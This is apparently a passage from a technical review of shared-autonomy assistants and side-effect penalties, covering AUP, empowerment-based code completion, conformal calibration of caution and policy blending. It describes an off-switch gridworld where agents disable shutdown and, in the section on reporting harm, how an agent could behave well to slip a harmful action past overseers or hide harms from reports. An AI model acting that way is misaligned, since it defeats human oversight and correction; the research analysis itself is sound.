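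A follow-up, *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020), treats shared control as a constrained problem with an explicit multiplier. The assistant adds a correction to the pilot's input and learns to keep the average correction as small as possible while keeping a reward for general safety above a floor. The designer sets the floor, and the algorithm finds the weight on the reward by raising the multiplier during training when the reward is below the floor and lowering it when the reward is above. Keeping corrections small also prevents the assistant from avoiding crashes by simply cancelling the pilot's input and staying still. The same assistant, trained only to avoid crashing, helped people both to land and to reach a target in mid-air, because the safety reward doesn't depend on the pilot's goal. For the same reason, it can't help a pilot who flies safely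 to the wrong place.

### Completing only what is predictable

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies a threshold to an assistant that suggests code while a person types. Ellis and colleagues train the assistant to write only the next stretch of text that a language model can readily predict, and then to stop. Many other code assistants write as much as they can, including parts the person would rather decide.

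They start from finished programs, cut each at a random point, and ask how much of the remaining text the assistant should have offered. The answer is the longest stretch for which

−log₂ P(stretch | text so far) < η

The threshold η is in bits, and the rule requires the whole stretch to have a probability above 2^−η. That is about 0.8 for η = 0.32 and 1/16 for η = 4. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens (the word fragments that language models write) a probability of 0.95 each and every token after that 0.4. The running product is 0.86 after three tokens and 0.34 after four. With η = 0.32, the assistant stops after three tokens. With η = 4, it writes five, and the last two are each probably wrong.

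Ellis and colleagues link this rule to empowerment through a measure from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. The measure, called effective empowerment, is the mutual information between what the person writes next, given how they actually behave, and the text that follows later. Mutual information is a difference between two entropies, where entropy (H) measures uncertainty in bits:

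I(next words; later text) = H(next words) − H(next words | later text) ≤ H(next words)

All three terms are also conditioned on the text so far. The inequality holds because entropy can't be negative. If the next words are predictable, their entropy is low, so the person has little influence to lose when the assistant writes them.

The bound shows that predictable words have little influence by this measure, which is what the method needs, but unpredictable words may have a lot of influence or none. For example, a programmer's choice of variable name is hard to predict and rarely matters. A word with little influence in bits can still be important, since a model may be 95% sure of a "less than" sign in a line where the wrong sign would break the program.

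Calculating the entropy exactly would require the person's true probabilities. Ellis and colleagues use a language model's probabilities instead, and they replace the average over everything the person might write with the single stretch of text in the data. If a person writes one thing 90% of the time and another 10%, the true entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits when the data contains the common one and 3.3 bits when it contains the rare one. They call the approximation rough and rely on it working in practice.

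Their first test used language models as simulated programmers on 554 competition problems. In each round, the programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then wrote up to 10 tokens of its own. The table compares the percentage of problems solved with η = 0.32 to the percentage solved with the best of several other assistants built on the same model.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Threshold method | Best alternative |
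|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 17.4 |

The method led in every row, although its lead in the fifth is about one standard error. An early version of the paper claimed an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned alternative. With the larger simulated programmer, the gain is close to that figure for Llama-3.1-8B but about 31% and 72% for the two Qwen models. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, omits the claim.

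The set-up also favors cautious assistants, because the simulated programmers could not change code once it was in the file, so one bad suggestion could ruin a solution. The method was compared only with other assistants, so it is hard to tell how much it helped and how much it merely avoided harm. Acceptance rates would have been a poor measure of success. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, an untrained model limited to 10 tokens had 54% of its suggestions accepted, against 32% for the threshold method, but the programmer solved only 15.6% of the problems with the untrained model's help.

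Eighteen people then tried the method on one of two Python exercises, such as simulating a player walking across a grid with lava squares. Each worked alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same Llama-3.1-8B model without the training, limited to 20 tokens. Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would rather use the threshold assistant (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion. More participants also found its suggestions relevant, but that difference was not significant.

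The preferred assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, against 333 for the other, and they were about half as long. Multiplying by the acceptance rates gives roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person, against 21. The preference fits the idea that people want an assistant to leave decisions to them, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people dislike interruptions. A comparison with an assistant that made equally few and equally short suggestions, but chose them some other way, would help separate the two explanations.

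### Prediction and goal inference

Ellis and colleagues present their method as an alternative to training on an inferred reward. Yet predicting what someone will write usually involves some idea of what they are trying to do. If the person has one of several goals, the probability of a stretch of text is

P(text) = the sum over goals of P(goal | text so far) × P(text | goal)

The first factor is the posterior from goal inference. A language model doesn't have to calculate it explicitly, but its predictions will be poor unless they reflect something like it. The assistant's instructions in the experiments include trying to infer what the person wants to write next.

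Text can pass the threshold for two reasons. A closing bracket passes because the person would write it whatever their goal, so the assistant doesn't need to infer the goal. This matches the paper's lay summary, which describes training on text that the assistant is confident everyone would write. A line that makes sense under only one goal passes if the assistant is sure enough of that goal. At η = 0.32, the goal needs a probability of about 0.8, the same condition as a weight of 0.1 in the original four-room example. At η = 4, the setting in the user study, four equally likely lines would all pass. This comparison makes η = 4 look slightly looser than it is, because η applies to a whole stretch of text, and a probability of 1 in 16 over ten tokens averages 0.76 per token.

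The training limits how much the method relies on goals, because the model that judges predictability is given the code so far but not the problem the programmer is solving. Text that depends on the problem therefore counts as unpredictable unless it can be inferred from that code.

So the method partly infers goals, but it never has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make, which Mindermann and Armstrong showed can't be done from behaviour alone. Because it only predicts behaviour, it can't correct mistakes either. If a programmer regularly stops a loop one step too early, a good predictor of their code will write the same error for them. An assistant that inferred the goal might fix the error, or might mistakenly change something the programmer intended.

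### What the designer still has to know

A threshold is easier to discuss than a coefficient of 0.001 because people can argue about whether an assistant should be 80% sure before it finishes their sentence, and they can notice when a setting seems wrong. Someone still has to pick the number, though. In one paper, Ellis and colleagues used η = 0.32 (a threshold of 4 in 5) with simulated programmers and η = 4 (1 in 16) with people, after participants in a pilot study tended to prefer the looser setting.

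Every threshold also depends on the estimate it is applied to. In the 2018 lander experiments, a copilot trained with the sideways-only pilot landed that pilot's craft in 46% of episodes, while one trained with the laggy pilot never landed it in 100 episodes. The second copilot had learned its values from a pilot who flew differently, and a margin around those values can't show that they are wrong.

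The same limit applies to the two days in the hall that no single weight could handle. On the day the person is only pacing, keeping four doors usable qualifies only if the margin is at least 31% of the best plan's apparent value of 0.87. On the day they ask for the kitchen, keeping the four doors usable is worth 0.9, and the assistant does as they ask only if the margin is below 10%. No single margin meets both conditions. A fixed floor fails too, because it would have to be at most 0.6 on the first day and above 0.9 on the second. To act correctly on both days, the assistant would need to know that its estimate is less reliable on the first.

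## A penalty weight as a belief about error, and its calibration

A designer who suspects that an assistant's goal is wrong could set the penalty weight to reflect that doubt. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, interpret their weight in roughly this way. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), starts from a reward function that a designer wrote and may have got wrong, rather than from a goal inferred from someone's behaviour. In both cases, the designer has to decide how far to trust a goal that may be mistaken.

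They treat writing a reward function as an iterated game in which the designers supply a function, the agent pursues it, and the designers correct the mistakes they notice. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, a correction fixes the problem. But if the robot breaks expensive equipment on the way, it can't do tasks that need that equipment, even after the correction. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the corrected reward, although nobody knows yet what that will be.

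### Charging for changes in ability

AUP uses a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random, in place of the unknown correct one. For each auxiliary reward, the agent estimates the total it could collect if it took a given action now and pursued only that reward afterwards. It makes the same estimate for doing nothing, and compares the two:

penalty = the sum, over the auxiliary rewards, of |value after the action − value after doing nothing|

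scale = the sum, over the auxiliary rewards, of the value after doing nothing

AUP reward = original reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

The mixing weight is the coefficient λ, which is zero or larger. Here it multiplies caution, whereas the Lagrange multiplier in the previous section multiplied value.

In the four-room hall, suppose there are four auxiliary rewards, each worth 1 to the robot if it enters one particular room. Suppose also that the robot can't move a box again once it has wedged it against a door. Doing nothing leaves each value at about 1, so the scale is 4. Blocking three doors reduces three of the values to 0, so the penalty is 3 and the ratio is 0.75. If keeping all the doors usable has no penalty, the assistant commits to its best guess when

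p > 0.6 + 0.75λ

At p = 0.87, any λ of 0.36 or more makes it wait.

Dividing by the scale means that doubling every auxiliary reward leaves the penalty unchanged. The original reward is not divided in this way, so it still has the problem of the missing scale. Turner and colleagues show that if a designer multiplies this reward by 10, λ must also be 10 times larger to produce the same behaviour.

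### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with a side effect that the reward didn't penalize. The agent could push a crate into a corner where it would be stuck, bump into a walking human, disable its own off-switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. It earned 1 for completing the task. The experimenters also kept a hidden score and deducted 2 from it for the side effect. By default, the agent had 30 random auxiliary rewards and a λ of 0.67.

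The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome. Relative reachability is an earlier method that penalises only losses in the agent's ability to reach states.

| Agent | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AUP, penalising only losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
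| AUP, learning without a model of the world | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, planning with a perfect model | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage an agent from disabling the off-switch. An agent that does nothing gets shut down and can then pursue no reward, so disabling the switch *raises* its auxiliary values compared with doing nothing. The agent without a model failed instead because it looked only one step ahead, and shutdown came later than that.

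Behaviour changed with λ much as it did with the weight on bits of choice. In the crate world, side effects appeared when λ was small. When λ was above 1, the agent never entered the goal cell in any world that had one. Entering it ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and finishing is worth 1 − λ.

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) reports a similar pattern in SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of living cells grow and die. With a single auxiliary reward and a λ that rose to 0.1 during training, the agent earned 98% as much reward as one without a penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. With λ at 0.5 it was more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

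### What the belief is about

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues say that λ, loosely speaking, expresses the designer's beliefs about how far the reward might be misspecified. Brown objected that this hard-codes an assumption about how correct the reward is.

The published values of λ are hard to interpret as beliefs. The default was 0.67 in the gridworlds and 0.1 in SafeLife, but nobody had found the SafeLife reward more trustworthy. The SafeLife version averages the penalty over the auxiliary rewards and leaves out the scale, so its λ is in different units. A designer who thinks there is a 30% chance that the reward is wrong can't convert that probability into a value of λ without experimenting.

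One reply to Brown is that designers in the iterated game can change λ between deployments, just as they change the reward. Turner suggests starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. The designers, rather than the agent, then set λ and revise it in response to evidence.

As with the lander's coefficient, this works only if the designers can recognise a bad result and recover from it. A designer who lowers λ until a robot works well in one building may not discover that this value is too low for the next building until the robot breaks something there.

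Turner's dissertation also gives λ a more exact meaning in a simplified model. The agent starts with a probability distribution over possible true rewards. At each step there is a fixed probability p that the designer reveals the true one, regardless of what the agent has done. Until then, the agent can act optimally by maximising the average of the possible rewards, minus λ times the average ability it has lost to pursue them, compared with a default policy such as doing nothing. In this model

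λ = p ÷ (1 − p)

If p is 0.1, λ is 0.11, and if p is 0.4, λ is 0.67. The designer's doubt about the reward goes into the distribution, while λ depends on how soon the correction is likely to come. The dissertation's text says that λ grows without limit as p approaches 0, but in the formula λ approaches 0. This agrees with another result in the same chapter, that the agent should maximise the average reward if correction is never expected.

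A team that reviews its robots every month has some basis for estimating p, and usually much less for estimating how wrong a reward is. However, the model's penalty isn't quite AUP's, because it credits gains in ability and has no scale, so designers can't use the model to choose a number for AUP. The model also assumes that the agent can't delay the correction.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), a separate paper on this model, suggests that penalising side effects is the right approach when an agent can learn the true objective only after a delay. The dissertation's experiments partly support this. Turner revealed the true reward at step 10 and compared AUP to an agent with no penalty on 1,000 random true rewards. AUP scored higher on 78% of the rewards in the crate world but only 49% in the world with the walking human.

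### Whose options the penalty protects

AUP preserves the agent's own ability to pursue other rewards, whereas the lander copilot's empowerment term was meant to preserve the person's options. Preserving either one also protects the other when the agent would otherwise damage something both the agent and the person need, such as a machine in a factory.

The penalty understates the person's loss of options when the agent can undo something that the person can't. Suppose the robot in the hall can clear the boxes from a blocked door in five steps, but the boxes are too heavy for the person to move. With the gridworlds' discount factor of 0.996, a five-step delay lowers the value of each of the three blocked rooms by about 2%. The penalty is then about 1.5% of the scale instead of 75%. At p = 0.87, λ would have to be about 18 to make the robot wait, although the person has lost the same three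 rooms as before.

AUP can also discourage help. If the robot gives the person the only key to a storeroom, the person gains an option, but AUP penalizes the robot for losing one. It also penalizes the robot for freeing a jammed door if that lets the robot into a new room, because AUP penalizes gains as well as losses.

An agent's options can conflict with those of people who need to correct it. Turner warns that an agent maximising its own power in a shared environment may prevent people from correcting it. Penalising the agent's gains helps prevent this, as the off-switch world showed. But the SafeLife agent neither assumes nor models anyone else in its environment, so a person's loss of options affects its penalty only if the agent's own prospects also change.

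### A weight that responds to harm

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of AUP's penalty but adjust λ while the agent runs. They object that AUP has no principled way to choose a λ that meets a safety target. They also replace the auxiliary values with numerical scores from any source, such as ratings by small language models, and call these sources overseers.

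At each step, the method works as follows:

1. The agent scores several candidate actions for usefulness. One of them is a safe baseline, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person.
2. The overseers score every candidate. An action's penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between its scores and the baseline's.
3. The system takes the action with the highest usefulness − λ × penalty, choosing the baseline if there is a tie.
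4. A person or an automatic check reports a loss between 0, for no harm, and 1.
5. The system updates the weight: new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

The target α is the rate of harm the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With both at 0.1, a harmful step with a loss of 1 raises the weight λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level on average when one step in ten is harmful.

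The update comes from conformal decision theory, which controls long-run error without assuming anything about how situations arise. The argument is short. Adding up all the updates over T steps gives

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) ÷ (η × T)

So the average loss can stay far above α only if λ keeps rising. But there is some value, λ_max, above which the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness. The system then always takes the baseline, which does no harm, and λ falls. If λ starts no higher than λ_max + η, then

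average loss ≤ α + ((λ_max − initial λ) ÷ η + 1) ÷ T

For example, if λ starts at 0, λ_max is 0.8, and α and η are both 0.1, the average loss is at most 19% after 100 steps and 10.9% after 1,000. This guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It requires that the baseline never does harm, that every other action has a penalty above zero, and that the system sees each loss exactly and immediately.

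The update also deals with the missing scale. If all the usefulness scores become ten times larger, λ_max rises to 8 and the updates can raise λ to match, so the designer doesn't have to choose a new weight. But this takes time. With the larger scores, the bound is 91% after 100 steps, which guarantees almost nothing, and 18.1% after 1,000.

### Tests of the calibration

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical acts such as deception and theft. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the possible actions for usefulness, and five overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them for qualities such as honesty and fairness. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the baseline's loss was zero by definition. The table gives averages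 over ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games.

| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

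The violation rates stayed within about three percentage points of their targets. They slightly exceeded the 5% target, which the bound allows over such short runs. With a 15% target, the restrained agent earned about as much as the unrestrained one in the first game but 21% less in the second. In a separate test on 300 code-editing tasks, targets of 5% and 10% for accepting deliberately sabotaged code led to acceptance rates of 5.0% and 9.7%.

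Overman and Bayati compared the method with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2 on a grid where eight species of animal multiply in summer and become sparse in winter. The agent has to reach a goal, and a step is harmful if it ends in a cell with any animals. Over runs of 1,000 steps, 22.5% of steps were harmful with the fixed weight and 22.9% with the adjustable one. The agent with the adjustable weight earned more reward, 70 against 62, and its rate of harm varied much less between runs.

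In shorter trials, the adjustable agent did less harm than the fixed one in summer (61 versus 88) but more in winter (55 versus 19), when it also explored almost twice as many cells. Overman and Bayati consider the extra winter harm worthwhile because each cell held fewer animals then and the agent earned more reward.

The baseline action, staying still, may not meet the requirement of being harmless in this grid, because by the published definition an agent that stays still in a cell with animals also does harm. The fixed-weight agent waited longer in summer, which may partly explain why it did more harm.

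### What still has to be chosen

The designer no longer fixes λ, but someone still has to choose α, decide what counts as harm and pick the baseline. In Overman and Bayati's method the user specifies the target rate, so the person being helped could set it. A rate, like a threshold, is also easier to discuss than a coefficient.

Whenever harm stays below the target, λ falls and the agent is allowed to do more harm. If the target is 10%, an agent that would do harm on 20% of its steps if unrestrained will tend to get more freedom until it does harm on about 10%. The guarantee covers only the average, and Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. At a target of 1%, even the long-run part of the bound permits ten harmful steps in every thousand, any of which could be a catastrophe.

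The update doesn't solve the problem of the two days in the hall either. Suppose the baseline is to keep all four doors usable. If the assistant blocks a door that the pacing person turns out to need, the person complains and λ rises. This makes the assistant more likely to refuse when the person asks for the kitchen the next day. The update doesn't treat that refusal as a mistake, because the method assumes the baseline does no harm and so gives the refusal a loss of zero.

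### Who reports the harm

The agent's behaviour changes λ by design, which is usually desirable because an agent that does no harm gets more freedom. But an agent that plans ahead could exploit this. With α and η at 0.1, fifty harmless steps lower λ by 0.5, so the agent could behave well for fifty steps to get one much worse action past the overseers. The selection rule applies to one step at a time and doesn't plan around λ, but the model that supplies the usefulness scores might. The bound on average loss would still hold, because it covers any sequence of situations and a loss can't exceed 1.

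The guarantee fails if the agent can influence the reports. The update keeps *reported* harm at the 10% target, so if the agent can hide half of its harmful actions, actual harm can rise to 20%. If it can hide nine in ten, actual harm can reach 100%.

Overman and Bayati analyse imperfect reports. A delay of up to D steps adds at most D ÷ T to the bound, and random errors that average to zero add a term that shrinks over time. Biased errors can add as much as the largest single error, and this amount never shrinks. When each report is either harm or no harm, hiding one harmful action is an error of 1, so the bound can become loose enough to allow harm on every step.

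This method therefore escapes Brown's dilemma only if the agent can't influence the reports. In the MACHIAVELLI games, the labels used for the loss came from separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that rated the actions for usefulness. The experiment didn't test whether an agent could influence its judge.

An honest person's reports can be biased too, because people mostly notice lost options when they try to use them. If the assistant blocks three doors and the person happens to want the fourth, they have no loss to report. The system records a loss of zero and lowers λ, which makes the assistant more likely to block doors next time.

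## Letting the weight follow confidence in the inferred goal

An assistant receives reports of harm only after it has acted, but its confidence in the inferred goal is available beforehand. Brown had tentatively suggested letting this confidence set the weight. Roboticists had been building similar systems for a decade. In a common design for robot arms and wheelchairs, a person steers and an assistant adjusts the steering, with more control given to the assistant as it becomes surer where the person is heading.

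### Blending two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, gave this design a general form called policy blending, which they developed further in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). At each moment the assistant predicts the person's goal, works out how it would move towards that goal, and mixes its own movement with the person's:

movement = (1 − s) × person's input + s × assistant's movement

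The assistant's share, s, is the mixing weight in this design and ranges from 0 to 1. It balances the inferred goal against the person's direct control rather than their options.

The prediction comes from IRL. A goal becomes less likely the more of a detour the person's path so far would be on the way to it. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that s should depend on how good the prediction is, and their simplest measure of that is how close the predicted goal is:

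confidence = 1 − distance ÷ D, or 0 if the distance is more than D

Suppose D is 50 cm and the designer sets s equal to the confidence. The person pushes the robot's hand straight ahead at 10 cm per second. The assistant infers that they want a bottle ahead and to the left, and its own command is 6 cm per second forward and 8 to the left. When the hand is 30 cm from the bottle, s is 0.4 and the hand moves at 8.4 cm per second forward and 3.2 to the left. At 10 cm, if neither command has changed, s is 0.8 and the hand moves at 6.8 forward and 6.4 to the left, although the person has not steered left.

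Confidence can also be the probability of the predicted goal, which is closer to what Brown had in mind.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested two rules for setting the assistant's share of control from its confidence in the inferred goal. Under the timid rule, the assistant's share rises with confidence but levels off before it has full control. Under the aggressive rule, the assistant takes charge as soon as confidence passes a threshold. Eight students moved their own arms to make a robot pick up one of two objects. In half the tasks, the experimenters told the robot which object the student wanted. In the other half, the robot assumed the student wanted whichever object was nearer. The student always wanted the farther one, so the robot was wrong until the student had moved well towards it.

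Tasks took 30.1 seconds longer when the prediction was wrong, and 19.4 seconds longer overall with the aggressive rule. But few designers would deploy a predictor that is wrong half the time, and Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that the aggressive rule would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in less than 16% of cases. On hard tasks with a correct prediction, it was faster for every student. On easy tasks, some students preferred the timid rule even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013) report in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* that all eight students were aged 18 to 28 and already familiar with robots or video games, so the 16% threshold may not hold for people who rely on an assistive arm.

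The person's reactions partly correct the weight. When the aggressive robot moved towards the wrong object, students quickly pulled against it, which lowered its confidence and returned control to them. But students also moved less precisely under the aggressive rule, which made their goals harder to predict. The weight therefore affects the evidence used to set it, and an assistant rewarded for being confident would have a reason to exploit this.

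Later work kept the general design but had trouble with the details. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) notes that confidence-based rules generally perform better because they account for uncertainty about the person's intent. But *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) warns that confidence estimates are noisy and that it is hard to define a rule that is neither too timid nor too aggressive. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. If a person steers a wheelchair to the left of a pillar and the assistant steers to the right, an equal blend drives the wheelchair into the pillar.

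### Two systems from 2026

In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a robot arm that has learned a movement for reaching each object on a desk. The assistant averages these movements, weighting each by the posterior probability of its goal, and then blends the average with the person's command. Its confidence is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. If a pen has a probability of 0.6, a ruler 0.3 and a stapler 0.1, the confidence is 0.3. If the pen and ruler each have 0.5, it is 0, even though the assistant has ruled out the stapler.

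Twelve people used the arm to pick up stationery. In some trials they kept to one object, in others they switched once, and in others they went back and forth. Ordinary confidence-based blending made people faster than no help did, but it didn't bring their commands closer to the robot's. When people went back and forth, their commands differed more from the robot's than they did with no help. To address this, Chen and colleagues let people feel what the robot has inferred. The arm resists movements that conflict with the inferred goal, and once confidence passes a fixed threshold it pulls towards that goal. Ten of the twelve preferred this version, and one preferred ordinary blending.

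The desk held three objects, and the assistant knew all of them. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, deal with kitchens and tabletops where nobody has listed the goals beforehand. They use a particle filter, a method that keeps a set of guesses, reweights them as evidence comes in, and replaces them with new guesses as the situation changes. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and proposes goals such as opening the oven. The system samples many proposals and groups those that mean the same thing.
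2. It stops when it estimates a 95% chance that the next proposal would match an earlier one. Each goal's starting probability is its share of the accepted proposals.
3. As the person moves the joystick, goals whose movements point the same way gain probability, up to a limit of 0.95.
4. If one goal's probability exceeds 0.8, the assistant takes a share of 0.1. Otherwise its share is 0.
5. If the person's input points away from the movement for every goal, the assistant gives them full control.

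The limit in step 3 lets the assistant revise the inferred goal quickly. Suppose two goals lie in opposite directions and β, which sets how strongly each input counts, is 1. Each input towards one goal multiplies its odds by about 7.4. Without the limit, after ten such inputs the person would have to make ten in the other direction to bring the odds back to even. With the limit, the odds never exceed 19 to 1, and two inputs in the other direction are enough to make the other goal more likely.

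Twelve people tried the system on a range of household tasks. On tasks the robot already had suitable skills for, they succeeded more often and finished sooner than with two other recent assistants, one of which takes over completely once it has settled on a goal. On unfamiliar tasks, the success rate reached 100% by the third attempt, compared with roughly 67% for an assistant that was told the goal aloud. But people made repeated attempts only with the new system, so some of that improvement may come from their own practice. Compared with steering the arm unaided, the system gave similar success rates and completion times but reduced the time people spent steering. Eleven of the twelve ranked it first.

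### Confident about the wrong list

A posterior measures how probable each goal on a list is relative to the others. If the true goal isn't on the list, the probabilities still add up to one, so all of the probability is on goals the person doesn't have.

In the four-room hall, suppose the person wants the fuse box on the wall, which the designer forgot to include as a possible goal. They walk in a direction that someone going to the kitchen would take 2% of the time and someone going to any other room would take 0.5% of the time. At each step, someone going to the kitchen takes the direct route 50% of the time.

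| Steps towards the fuse box | Probability of the kitchen | Gap to the next room | Chance of these steps if the kitchen is the goal | Chance of the direct route if the kitchen is the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.04% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.0008% | 12.5% |

After three steps the assistant is 96% sure of the kitchen, although the steps fit the kitchen very poorly. Bayes' rule divides by the total over all four rooms, which removes the information that none of them fits. Measuring confidence by the gap doesn't help, because the gap comes from the same probabilities.

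Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with a simulated robot arm in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*. The assistant was programmed with two possible goals, and they traced the best path to a third. The probability of one of the two known goals quickly went to 1, so an assistant that set its share of control by that probability would have taken full control and moved the arm toward the wrong goal. They note that any other rule based on the posterior would have led to the same kind of mistake.

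### Asking whether any goal fits

Zurek and colleagues measure confidence by how well each goal explains the person's movements, without comparing it to the other goals. They do this by estimating β, the rationality parameter, separately for each goal. The closer the person's path is to optimal for a goal, the higher the estimate for that goal. The formula is

estimated β = (steps × dimensions of movement) ÷ (2 × (b + excess cost))

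The excess cost is the cost of the person's path so far plus the best route from here, minus the cost of the best path from the start. The constant b comes from the prior on β and keeps the estimate of β low until there is enough evidence. The assistant helps with the most likely goal, and its share is 1 − 1/β when the estimate is above 1 and 0 otherwise.

Someone walking across a floor moves in two dimensions, so the estimate is the number of steps divided by the sum of b and the excess cost. If b is 2, ten steps straight towards the kitchen, with no excess cost, give an estimate of 5, and the assistant's share is 0.8. Ten steps with an excess cost of 8 give an estimate of 1, and the person keeps full control.

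Eleven people then used a keyboard to control the simulated arm. When the goal was known, this method did about as well as blending by distance. When people reached for an unknown goal or did an unknown task, pouring from a cup, they made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with distance-based blending. They did about as well as with no assistance, because the assistant had left control to them. Low confidence in every goal is also a sign that the assistant has something to learn. People gave five demonstrations of each new task, and the assistant used IRL to infer a cost function from them. Pouring then took less effort than it did without assistance.

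Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the method may mistake a very noisy operator with a known goal for someone pursuing a new one. The assistant would then give less help to the person who needs it most.

The formula also has the problem of the missing scale, because it compares β to 1, and that comparison means something only after the designer has fixed the units of cost. After ten steps along a slightly crooked route with an excess cost of 2, the estimate of β is 2.5 and the assistant's share is 0.6. If the designer records the same costs in units a tenth as large, the excess becomes 20, the estimate falls to 0.45 and the assistant gives no help.

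Zurek and colleagues took the idea from work by Bobu and colleagues (2020) on robots that learn from demonstrations and physical corrections. In that work, the robot lacks a feature of the cost function rather than a whole goal. Suppose a cup-carrying robot's cost function includes only the height of its hand and the length of its path, and its owner keeps pushing the arm away from a laptop. A robot that treated this list of features as complete would infer that the owner likes long paths. Bobu and colleagues' robot bases its confidence on how well its features can explain the push, and changes its cost function only in proportion to that confidence.

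Newer systems use other signs that something is missing. *BlenDAgger* (2026) gives the person more control when the current situation is far from the robot's training data, measured by the distance to the tenth-nearest example. This measure can't detect a new goal in a familiar scene, but the system also gives the person more control when their action differs from the one the robot predicted, or when they push hard.

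Fu and colleagues' check hands back control when the person's input points away from every listed goal, but input meant for an unlisted goal can easily point toward a listed one by accident. If two listed goals need movements in exactly opposite directions, no input can point away from both. Their 95% coverage target is based on an estimate of whether the language model would propose something new, but a person may want something the model would never propose.

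A designer could also add "something else" to the list as a separate goal. In the fuse-box example, suppose this fifth candidate starts with a probability of 0.05 and assigns equal probability to steps in ten directions. After two steps towards the fuse box, its probability is 0.82. If it starts at 0.001, it reaches 0.71 after four steps. A low starting probability delays the discovery that the person has an unlisted goal, but doesn't prevent it unless it is zero.

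### What to do when nothing fits

When confidence is low, these systems return control to the person or help less. This is sensible if the person can manage alone, but it would not have freed the simulated person in Du and colleagues' grid, who needed the assistant to switch to empowerment.

Chen and colleagues' arm has a small part of such a fallback. A robot arm can reach positions, called singularities, in which it can no longer move its hand in some directions. The system measures how close the arm is to one and steers the person away, whatever their goal is. This protection overrides the guidance towards the goal if the arm is dangerously close and confidence in the goal is low, but the guidance prevails if the arm is only approaching a singularity and confidence is high. Confidence therefore helps determine whether the system serves the goal or preserves freedom of movement, though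 this is only the freedom of the robot's hand in its next movement.

A full version would need an estimate of the person's empowerment, which requires a model of what they can do and what their actions lead to. It would also need something useful to do while the person is in control, such as moving boxes. The simplest way to combine the two would be to let C be the assistant's confidence that its model of the person is right, and score each plan by

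C × value for the inferred goals + (1 − C) × κ × bits of choice

This method uses the earlier weighted sum, with a weight per bit of w = κ × (1 − C) ÷ C. The constant κ (kappa) still sets how much a bit is worth, but w now falls as confidence C rises.

This score can give the right action on both days in the hall. No fixed weight could, because the day with the pacing person required a w of at least 0.135 and the day with the person who asked for the kitchen required a w below 0.05. If C is 0.3 on the first day and 0.9 on the second, any κ between about 0.06 and 0.45 works for both. The designer still has to choose a constant, but a wide range of values is now acceptable.

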